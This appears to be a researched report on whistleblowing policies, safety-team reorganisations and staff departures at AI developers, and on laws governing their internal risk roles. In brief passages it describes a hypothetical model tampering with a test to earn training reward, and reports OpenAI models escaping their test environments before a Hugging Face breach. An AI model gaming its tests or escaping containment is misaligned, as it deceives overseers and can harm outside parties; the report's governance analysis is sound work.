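### Reporting a breach at Anthropic

Anthropic has a separate channel for suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. By 2024, current and former staff could file a report from a personal device on an outside company's platform. The platform gave them a password they could use to return, add documents and answer questions without giving their name. This solves a common problem with anonymous reports, which is that nobody can question the reporter. But someone could still be identified if they reported a fact that only they knew.

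Anthropic published its policy on these reports in December 2025. The policy is written for employees and board members, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people who report problems at AI companies. Research partners and organisations that evaluate models also seem able to use the reporting channel, which runs on NAVEX's software. Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026, describes the process for staff with somewhat different rules.

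| | Policy of December 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) | A choice that includes the RSO and an executive who doesn't report to the RSO |
| Reports about the RSO | Go to Anthropic's president | Go to at least one board member |
| Checks on the process | Monitoring, with internal and external reviews | Updates to the board every quarter |

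The choice of recipients is a clear improvement for an engineer who doesn't trust the RSO. The new rule on complaints about the RSO may change less than it seems to, because the board member who receives them could be Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

It is also unclear which complaints count as being about the RSO. Suppose an engineer reports that Anthropic released a model with incomplete tests, and the RSO had approved the release. The report doesn't accuse the RSO of anything, but an honest investigator would have to ask what the RSO knew. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms and document its findings. But the policy doesn't specify who investigates, so the RSO could end up judging their own decision.

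The quarterly updates help here because they have to cover reports that Anthropic couldn't substantiate as well as those it could, so an RSO who wrongly dismissed a complaint would still have to let the directors know it existed. How much this helps depends on how detailed the updates are, since "one report, not substantiated" gives a director little to ask about. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, but it can choose whether to tell the public.

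AIWI welcomed the December policy and noted that Anthropic had published it without a scandal or pressure from a regulator. Its main criticism was that the policy covers only some kinds of misconduct. Other kinds fall under policies that Anthropic hasn't published, and AIWI found it confusing how the policies fit together. AIWI also couldn't tell which law was supposed to protect staff who raise concerns internally, or exactly which outside partners the policy covered. Anthropic doesn't seem to have replied publicly.

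An employee worried about a model's hacking ability might find no breach to report, because the third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy no longer covers cyber operations. Anthropic said in the Future of Life Institute's November survey, *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), that staff could also report credible safety concerns that don't involve a breach of a specific policy, but outsiders can't check how it handles such reports.

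Besides relying on people to come forward, Anthropic gives at least 200 employees each Risk Report unredacted, and gives most other staff a version with very few redactions. If a report describes a safeguard that an engineer knows is broken, the engineer can object. This may work better than a hotline in some cases, because an employee may not realise that something is a problem until they read the company's claim that all is well. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That review would probably catch a missing report. It doesn't cover substantive outcomes, so it would probably miss a test too weak to reveal anything.

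The company also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. The RSO might then learn of a problem that no employee had noticed. But staff who know the company logs so much of their work may doubt that any report is anonymous.

### Raising a concern at OpenAI

OpenAI was the first leading AI developer to publish its internal reporting policy, in October 2024, after a public dispute over its restrictive non-disclosure agreements. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised that version because it routed reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

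OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, revised in January 2026, puts the compliance team in charge of the process and treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. Staff can report misconduct to a manager, human resources, the legal or compliance teams, or an anonymous hotline called the Integrity Line. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, checks that the investigating team has no conflict of interest, and normally gives an update within 30 days.

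OpenAI prefers that staff first use ordinary discussions to raise AI safety concerns, such as weak safeguards or noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework. If that doesn't work, they can go to the compliance team or the Integrity Line. The compliance team then asks experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, but according to the policy, this process isn't a formal investigation.

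The difference makes sense because many arguments about safety are honest disagreements, and a researcher who thinks a safeguard is too weak isn't necessarily accusing anyone of wrongdoing. But the policy counts intentional violations of OpenAI's safety policies as misconduct. Whether a breach of the framework gets a formal investigation may therefore depend on whether it was intentional, which is often what an investigation would need to find out.

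At OpenAI these reports go to the compliance team, and at Anthropic they go to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The compliance team doesn't decide whether to release a model, so it has less reason to defend the decision, but it needs experts to explain the problem. The RSO is likely to understand the problem at once, but may have approved the release and so have more reason to defend it. OpenAI's policy doesn't mention the head of safety, who might hear about a concern only if the compliance team asks for advice.

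AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the revised policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI company had published. AIWI had made 13 recommendations after reviewing the old version, and judged that the new one at least partly met eight of them. OpenAI replied that it had already been revising the policy when it received the review.

AIWI also found that the policy doesn't explain how independent the compliance team is from executives. The policy offers no appeal, no separate route for complaints about senior leaders and no commitment to report regularly to the board on how staff use the channel. California law requires some of these things, and OpenAI may do them without mentioning them in its policy. The lack of an appeal seems the most serious gap for safety concerns, because an engineer who thinks the compliance team has misunderstood a technical risk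 has no stated right to take the matter to the Safety and Security Committee.

### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Other developers have disclosed much less. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that its policy was public, but pointed to Google's general code of conduct and several internal policies. In January 2026, AIWI still counted Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta as not having published their policies.

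The survey answers suggest large differences:

- **Google DeepMind** said its policy covers breaches of its safety framework as well as safety concerns that break no rule. It also said that it acknowledges reports within 7 days and gives a final outcome within 90, and that staff can go to regulators if it misses a deadline.
- **xAI** said its policy explicitly covers only violations of laws and regulations. It allows anonymous reports but specifies no technical measures to protect the reporter's identity, and it sets no deadlines.

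An xAI engineer who saw colleagues skip a test that the company had promised to run might therefore have nothing to report, unless skipping it was also illegal. These answers all come from the companies themselves. AIWI's *AI Companies* mentions an evaluation of whistleblowing systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that ranked Google among the bottom three, which is a reason for some doubt about Google DeepMind's answers. The Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer the survey's questions on whistleblowing.

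Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, responded when Transformer asked about publishing a policy. Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, said that an AI company he didn't name had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to get such policies published.

A good policy also doesn't help if staff avoid it. AIWI, a whistleblowing charity, interviewed current and former employees and contractors at leading AI companies and found that many didn't know about or understand their employer's channels. One said it felt uncomfortable even to ask. People who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity may be unusually distrustful, so the interviews don't show how common the problem is.

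AIWI also warns that people who report internally account for more than 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. However, most whistleblowers start by reporting internally, and a company can punish someone for reporting only if it knows or suspects they did. The figure is therefore a better argument for making anonymity work than for avoiding internal channels altogether.

### Whether developers publish the results

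No leading AI developer seems to publish how many internal reports it receives and what comes of them. Anthropic has come closest. According to AIWI, it informally shared some information about how its reporting channel is used while reviewing its policy with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Under its current policy, Anthropic promises regular figures only to its board.

Publishing such figures is fairly common elsewhere. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports.

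An AI developer would publish the most useful figures if it counted safety reports separately from complaints about colleagues and gave the share it confirmed, how long it took and how many people left after making a report. Outsiders could then tell roughly whether a low number of reports meant few problems or a lack of trust in the channel. A developer that received only two safety reports in a year might have to publish a range instead, because colleagues could otherwise work out who had made them.

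## What has happened to ethics and safety staff at technology companies

AI developers publish little about internal complaints, so outsiders mostly hear from ethics and safety staff when researchers interview them or when staff leave. The interviews help explain why the work is difficult. It is much easier to count departures than to tell what difference they made.

### What ethics staff have told researchers

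*Legitimating the Legitimate* (2014), by Linda Treviño, Niki den Nieuwenboer and colleagues, drew on interviews with the 40 officers who found it hard to justify their budgets. The officers' role had legal and public support, but many of their colleagues didn't accept it. Den Nieuwenboer told Diepenbrock that business leaders tend to assume "they don't hire crooks", so they see little reason to worry about how employees behave. Winning colleagues over left the officers less time to find problems. The study relied on the officers' own accounts and didn't test whether those who won acceptance prevented more misconduct.

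Technology companies created similar posts in the late 2010s, as public concern grew about privacy, misinformation and biased algorithms. Emanuel Moss and Jacob Metcalf, of the research institute Data & Society, interviewed people in these posts for *Ethics Owners* (2020). They found that these "ethics owners" had to turn broad principles into routines that engineers would accept, such as checklists and review meetings. In an earlier article with danah boyd, they warned that ethics owners may come to share their industry's assumptions, including that better technology can fix most problems and that ethics has to fit the market. An ethics owner who doubts that a product should exist might end up proposing a new privacy setting for it. The interviews took place when the job was new, so some of the confusion people described may have passed.

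Bogdana Rakova, Jingying Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. Many described companies that acted only after outside pressure, such as bad press. Some did responsible AI work on top of their official job, and their companies judged products by measures that had little to do with fairness or safety. Someone who spent a month removing a bias from a product could therefore get no credit for it in an annual review. Because the interviewees worked at many kinds of organisation, the study is better evidence of common complaints than of how any one company works.

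Ethics staff also take personal risks, according to *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), for which Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people. Their companies prioritised launching products, and ethics was hard to express in the metrics managers used to set goals. Frequent reorganisations also cut ethics staff off from the colleagues they relied on for information. Staff had little formal support, so they had to risk their reputations and careers whenever they raised an objection, which was especially risky for those from marginalised groups.

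Reorganisations, including the closures and mergers that followed, can cut safety staff off from information even when nobody loses a job. Suppose a safety researcher has spent a year getting to know the engineers who train a model, and they now mention odd results over lunch. If the company moves the researcher to another team, the researcher may stop hearing about those results.

Engineers outside ethics teams can feel just as powerless. *It's about power* (David Gray Widder, Derrick Zhen and colleagues, 2023) draws on a survey of 115 people who work on software and interviews with 21. Their concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Many recognised an ethical problem but couldn't resolve it, because they feared for their job or visa or because the company had reasons to carry on, so more ethics training would do little for them. The researchers recruited people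 who had ethical concerns to describe, so the study can't show how common such concerns are.

None of these studies compared products or decisions at companies with strong and weak ethics teams. Their interviewees may also have been unusually frustrated or unusually committed to the work. Nobody seems to have published a similar study of safety leads at AI developers in 2025 or 2026. AIWI's interviews with staff about reporting channels are probably the closest, but they covered a narrower subject.

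### Google, Twitter, Microsoft and Meta

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes how companies including Meta, Google and Twitter hired idealistic workers to build safeguards against the harm their platforms might do. Several later broke up these teams or lost the teams' leaders.

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, co-wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. Gebru set conditions for staying, and in December Google said it accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her. Mitchell searched company files for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents out of its systems.

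Google then put another executive, Marian Croak, in charge of responsible AI research, and in May 2021 it announced plans to double its AI ethics staff to 200. A larger staff did not necessarily mean more influence over products. In April 2023 Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance work, had overruled reviewers on her own team who thought the chatbot Bard wasn't ready for release. Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior executives, who decided to launch Bard as an experiment. On either account, the reviewers could object but had no power to delay the release.

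Twitter's ethics team, since closed, had a clearer effect on a product than most ethics teams can show. The team was called META (machine learning ethics, transparency and accountability), and Rumman Chowdhury, one of Rakova's co-authors, became its leader in 2021. That year Twitter's researchers tested the algorithm that chose which part of a photo to show in a preview. They found that it favoured women over men by 8 percentage points and white people over Black people by 4. Twitter largely stopped using the algorithm and let users see whole photos.

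Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and dismissed about half its employees within days, including most or all of the Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability (META) team. The cuts reached so many departments that they don't show Musk singled out ethics. In March 2023 the company published much of the code behind its recommendations, which made it more open in one respect. But code alone doesn't reveal whom an algorithm favours, and Twitter had lost the staff whose job was to measure this and publish the results.

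Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 members in 2020. Platformer reported that a reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven, and that Microsoft laid off the rest in March 2023 during company-wide job cuts. An executive had told the team that senior leaders were pressing to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. The team had warned that an image generator could take work from artists by imitating their style. Team members said Microsoft tested the product in some countries without adopting their proposals, while Microsoft said it had made changes to address the concerns.

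Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which wrote the company's rules, and said it was adding people in product teams to apply them. In its 2024 transparency report, the company said more than 400 people worked on responsible AI, up from 350. Closing the ethics and society team was therefore more a loss of one kind of work than a general retreat. The team had helped designers think through what the rules meant for a product before they built it, and a central office may struggle to do that for hundreds of products.

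Meta moved most of its responsible AI team to its generative AI division in November 2023 and sent others to work on AI infrastructure. The company said the staff would be closer to the products and would keep working on responsible AI. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had earlier led Meta's responsible AI work, later ran OpenAI's catastrophic risk team, and Meta's chief ethicist, Chloé Bakalar, became OpenAI's head of ethics, but both held their new posts for less than a year.

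### OpenAI from 2023 to 2025

OpenAI has created, merged and closed more safety teams than any other leading AI developer. In July 2023 its head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, stepped down. According to a report in *The Information*, summarised by Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), the company gave up looking for a replacement and divided the work among three teams. Safety Systems worked on releasing models safely, Superalignment on controlling future AI more intelligent than people, and Preparedness on testing models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI later added AGI Readiness, which studied whether the company and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Mission Alignment, which promoted the company's stated aim of benefiting humanity.

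| Team | When it ended | What happened to its work or staff |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | Joined the wider research department |
| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Moved to other teams |
| Mission Alignment | Early 2026 | Seven employees moved to other teams |
| Preparedness | July 2026, but OpenAI denies this | Separate leads for each subject report to the head of safety |

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but Leike said the team had been struggling to get enough for its research. *Fortune* later reported that the team never received the 20%.

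An essay in Lawfare argued that the best explanation for the closure was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. The missing computing power is better evidence for this than the resignations, because it shows that the team lacked what it needed while it still existed, whatever its leaders thought of the company. But OpenAI might have been short of computing power everywhere, and it kept doing research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend.

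Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at the company remained by August 2024. He thought people were "sort of individually giving up" rather than leaving as a group. John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work, went to Anthropic that August, and Lilian Weng, who ran Safety Systems, left in November.

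OpenAI's AGI Readiness team closed in October, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Its economics work went to the company's new chief economist, but Fortune (2024) noted that Brundage didn't specify where the other staff would go. Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, though he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He said he left partly because of limits on what he could publish. An adviser who leaves to speak freely may influence the public more, but no longer sees the company's plans.

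OpenAI's Preparedness team changed leaders quickly. In July 2024 the company moved its first head, Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning without announcing it. A former senior employee told Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any power. Candela took over, but stepped down in the spring of 2025 to become what he called an intern on a healthcare team. A spokesperson said OpenAI had already divided the team's work among several groups and put the Safety Advisory Group in charge of governance. That group's chair, Sandhini Agarwal, had been at the company for five years, but the position was to rotate every year.

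Rotating the chair can bring in new ideas and stop one person from becoming too comfortable with the people they check, but a chair may leave just as they have learned who holds the important information. A former employee told Obsolete that knowledge of safety procedures was so divided that they could never tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept the promise or who was working on it. This is only one person's account, but even a determined safety lead would struggle in the situation it describes.

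### OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in early 2026, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist. In February the company also appointed Dylan Scandinaro as head of Preparedness. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had worked on pricing and safety policies, resigned that month over advertisements in ChatGPT, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She thought advertising could make the company less interested in AI's larger effects on society, though she didn't object to advertising in itself.

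Mrinank Sharma, who headed Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned the same week. He wrote in his resignation letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, according to *The Safety Exodus*, an online article. He also wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, so it is difficult to tell how much of his criticism concerned Anthropic.

The largest change to OpenAI's safety organisation came in July. Maxwell Zeff reported in *Wired* that Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems since 2024, was leaving after a reorganisation that brought safety and research closer together. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems. Chen said OpenAI was training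 models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate.

Heidecke doesn't seem to have criticised the company publicly. The Free Press Journal (2026) tied the departure to the restructuring rather than to any stated disagreement about safety. Achiam announced in the same week that he was leaving after nearly nine years, and reportedly told colleagues that no single incident had led to the decision, according to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026). Agarwal also left in July.

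Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that OpenAI still had a head of Preparedness at the time. By the end of July, it was unclear whether it still did. In August, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team and given its subjects, such as biological and cyber risk, to senior staff in existing teams. Scandinaro, who had led the team for about five months, took on a different focus, according to Fame Systems' *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (2026).

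*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its report. The two accounts largely match, since both describe separate people in charge of separate risks, but they differ on whether those people still form a team. The disagreement is partly about what "team" means, but it would help to know whether the group has its own budget, whether it meets regularly and who writes its overall assessment of a model.

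Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, had also left in July, without a public announcement. According to the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*, she had worked on ethical approaches to developing models, how people interact with AI and whether machines could be conscious. A person familiar with the role said that Bakalar was the company's only dedicated ethicist and that OpenAI had no replacement. The company replied that "AI ethics doesn't live with one owner or team at OpenAI". Bakalar had also argued at a conference that ethics was everyone's responsibility and that no one person should be "the moral centre of an AI developer".

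Bakalar's remark is a reasonable argument against leaving ethics to one person, but it doesn't show that a company needs nobody in charge of it. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly found that employers made more progress on diversity when they put someone in charge of it, and the same could be true of questions such as how a chatbot should treat a lonely user. Many teams may care about that question without any of them having time to study it.

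Three months later David Robinson left OpenAI. He said he had led the writing of the safety reports published with its major launches. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) gives the number of launches as 12. Robinson was also the main drafter of the second version of the Preparedness Framework, according to Cheng's *OpenAI安全团队持续地震！负责人离职，三名员工因泄密被开* (2026), a Chinese article based partly on *Business Insider*'s report of his departure.

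In an essay in *The Atlantic*, Robinson wrote that OpenAI's "culture is broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his main argument, that OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. He thinks this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as models become more capable. He wants AI companies to be as rigorous as nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety measures.

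Robinson's resignation is more informative than most, because he had read the results of many safety tests and his criticism was specific. It's possible to disagree with him, since AI developers have learned a lot by trial and error about how people misuse chatbots, and a company can usually correct a chatbot's mistakes after release. Trial and error is much harder to defend for a model that can break into other companies' computers, because its first serious error may do lasting damage.

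Around the same time, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Nobody has reported a link to Robinson's resignation. Every company has to protect secrets, so the dismissals may have been justified. But safety staff who see colleagues lose their jobs over such allegations may be more careful about what they write down or discuss with outsiders, even when the company would allow it.

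### Whether safety staff should work inside research teams

OpenAI has moved safety staff into research at least twice. When it did so with Superalignment in 2024, Aaron Holmes considered the case for the move in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but acknowledged that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. The 2026 reorganisation was the second in less than two years to put safety under a research leader (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

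The best argument for this is that safety staff can influence a model earlier. If a developer plans to reward a model during training whenever its code passes a test, a safety researcher on the training team might notice in the first week that the model could earn the reward by tampering with the test, and the team could fix this in an afternoon. A separate safety team might discover the problem three months later, when the model has already learned to cheat and the launch is a week away. Chen made this argument to *Wired*, saying that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

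Safety staff in a research team also learn more than those in a separate team, because they can see failed experiments that never reach a formal report and can use the same tools as the people who build the model. Researchers may take a warning more seriously from a colleague who helped train the model than from a reviewer they meet twice a year. A separate team can lose touch with how the company makes its models, and may then test for problems that no longer matter.

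One drawback is that nobody may assess all the risks together, which Constantin considered the main change at Preparedness. For example, one specialist might find that a model can plan a complicated laboratory procedure but not obtain the materials, while another finds that it can break into a supplier's ordering system. Each might judge the risk in their own subject tolerable, although the two abilities together could be dangerous. OpenAI's answer is that all the specialists report to Jain, who could combine their findings. Whether that works depends on how much time and staff Jain has for it, given how often OpenAI now releases models.

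The more serious problem is that the people who judge a model come to share the goals of the people who build it. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* (2026), a newsletter essay, describes a reporting line at OpenAI that runs from the safety teams to Glaese and then to Chen. As head of alignment, Glaese has spent much of her time on safety, so the criticism applies more to Chen, who is responsible for producing better models. If Jain wants to delay one of them, the disagreement may go to an executive whose work the delay would set back. Wells Fargo's retail division and NASA's shuttle programme had similar arrangements, and in both, the people responsible for spotting trouble deferred to those they were meant to check.

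These arguments are strongest for different kinds of work. People trying to make a model safer benefit greatly from working beside its builders and lose little, because a safer model helps the whole team. Working that closely is less useful and riskier for people who decide whether the model is safe enough to release, because their answer may disappoint the builders. OpenAI's reorganisation covers both kinds of work, and only the board-level Safety and Security Committee remains clearly outside the research department.

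No study seems to have compared separate and embedded safety teams at AI developers. OpenAI's repeated reorganisations aren't a good test, because the company's models, leaders and competitors changed at the same time. The reorganisations do suggest that OpenAI hasn't yet found an arrangement it wants to keep. According to Gizmodo, the generous reading is that the industry is immature and the points at which a model needs safety checks keep changing.

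### Why a departure is weak evidence of harm

People leave AI developers for many reasons, including money, exhaustion and the chance to start a company. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI also lost its chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer and Fidji Simo, its second most senior executive. Sources told Axios (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026) that the changes were strategic, and one described them as an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. Fortune (2026) listed several other product and sales executives who had left since April. If the sources are right, some of the safety departures may have been part of a general reshuffle before the company's IPO.

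A large company will also lose some safety staff every year even if it treats them well, so it helps to estimate how many:

expected departures = number of staff × yearly rate of leaving × years

About 14 of the 30 people in Kokotajlo's count left OpenAI in the first eight months of 2024. If a fifth of the company's staff normally left each year, about four would have gone in that time (30 × 20% × 8/12). The 20% rate is a guess, but even twice that rate would give only eight departures. So something other than normal turnover probably drove people away, though the count came from a critic of the company and doesn't show how many people OpenAI hired.

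What former employees say is also hard to interpret. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later dropped the practice and said it wouldn't take anyone's shares. A polite farewell from before the change may therefore be little evidence that the person had no complaints. But someone who leaves after losing an argument may remember the company as more reckless than it was.

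A departure can help safety at another company. Leike and Schulman both left OpenAI for Anthropic, where they could continue similar research. OpenAI lost their knowledge, but the public may not have lost much if another leading developer put it to use. That benefit matters less if the developer they left later releases the more dangerous model.

### What changed after people left

Better evidence would come from what a company did differently after its safety staff left, and there is some from OpenAI. In April 2025, after OpenAI had closed two safety teams and twice changed the leader of its Preparedness team, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Obsolete noted that OpenAI had also released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. The next day the company published a revised Preparedness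 Framework, which dropped a promise to test versions of its models specially trained to perform better in risky areas such as bioengineering. OpenAI said that its safety practices remained very rigorous and that descriptions of reduced testing were unfair.

The same commercial pressure could have caused both the departures and these changes. Google hadn't lost its safety leaders in the same way that spring, yet it had also released a leading model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, without a safety report. OpenAI had also squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into a week in the spring of 2024, before most of the departures. Safety staff who stay may not be able to slow down a company that is racing its rivals.

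The attack on Hugging Face raises a similar problem of timing. OpenAI missed several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that these came weeks before the attack. Heidecke's departure became public only a few weeks before OpenAI confirmed the incident. At least some of the warnings therefore probably came while Safety Systems and Preparedness still had their old structure, so having separate teams didn't prevent the failure. The reorganisation may have made it harder to respond. Axios cited a *Wired* report that OpenAI's alignment teams were going through a messy reorganisation when the company discovered what its models had done.

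OpenAI was more cautious in some ways after the reorganisation. Its decision to slow work on Astra, at least, is evidence that the merger did not end serious safety work. But after the attack, OpenAI might have been as cautious under almost any structure.

The effects of Robinson's departure may be easier to track because much of his work is public. Outsiders can compare OpenAI's safety reports before and after October 2026 to check whether the company still describes its tests in detail, publishes unfavourable results and releases each report on the day its model launches. If the reports get shorter or later while the models become more capable, the public will have lost information, whether or not Robinson could have prevented it by staying.

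## Designing the role at an AI developer

OpenAI can replace Robinson, but California law now requires it and every other large AI developer to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they release a new model. Each company still decides who does the assessments and whether that person can delay the release. European rules are more specific about how a company should divide this work, and some researchers want developers to go further than those rules.

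### What the law already requires

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning harm on a very large scale. The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on roles. Meta refused to sign, though the Act still applies to it.

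Signatories promise to assign four responsibilities. The Code describes an allocation that automatically counts as good enough:

- **Oversight** goes to a committee of the board or another independent body.
- **Ownership** of the risks goes to the executives whose work creates them, such as the head of research.
- **Support and monitoring** goes to an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't run research or product development.
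- **Assurance** goes to someone such as the head of internal audit, who tells the board whether the other arrangements are adequate.

A company may divide the work differently to suit its structure, but it may then have to convince the regulator. Anthropic, for example, couldn't make Jared Kaplan its only monitoring executive and still rely on the ready-made allocation, because he is chief science officer as well as Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Anthropic may have chosen somebody else, since GovAI notes that it has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations. OpenAI would have the same difficulty with Mia Glaese, whose job covers both research and safety.

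Signatories must also give people in these roles appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. Such a rule might have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team, which reportedly never got the computing power it had been counting on. But "appropriate" is hard to enforce. Outsiders could more easily check a commitment to minimum staffing or investment, which GovAI suggested Anthropic make for its safety goals.

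The European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these parts of the act since August 2026. It can fine a company for breaching the act, but not merely for departing from the Code.

California requires less. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must describe in its safety framework its approach to "internal governance practices" that ensure it carries out the framework. A short paragraph about a committee might satisfy this requirement. The act doesn't require a safety lead, a reporting line or a veto.

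The act is more specific about reporting channels. A large developer must give staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents an anonymous way to report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. The company must send the person who made the report a monthly update, and it must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses one of those officers, the act lets the company withhold it from that officer but doesn't require it to.

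The act also makes it harder to use a reorganisation as a pretext for dismissing a safety lead. A lead who sues only has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the lead anyway.

New York nearly required the role. The RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, required large developers to designate senior compliance personnel. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), amendments in March 2026 replaced that requirement with California's wording about internal governance. The amendments also removed an annual independent audit, whistleblower protections, and a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

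From January 2027, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will require developers to describe their governance "in detail" and to name three people whom officials can contact. These contacts need not have any influence over releases, but New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, so it could ask developers to say more about who makes release decisions. The department's new AI office is still small. In September 2026, Spangler reported its first full-time hire in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. In November, EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the attorney general was setting up a separate enforcement team.

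Illinois kept the audit requirement that New York dropped. It was the first state to make large developers hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits don't start until January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

| Law | What it requires about roles | Who enforces it | Largest fine |
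|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code | Signatories assign responsibilities at every level | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | A description of internal governance and an anonymous channel | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | A detailed description of internal governance and named contacts | Attorney general and a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
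| Illinois (audits from 2028) | A yearly independent audit | Attorney general | $3 million per violation |

The state laws may not last. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft federal bill that would override them, let the government block unsafe models, and impose a duty of care on AI companies. A safety lead might have more influence under the bill, because an objection would carry more weight if a regulator could also stop the release.

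### Three lines of defence

A developer that wants to do more than the legal minimum can adopt a risk management model that many banks use. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, adapted it for AI in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). The model separates the people who take risks from the people who monitor them, and has a third group audit both.

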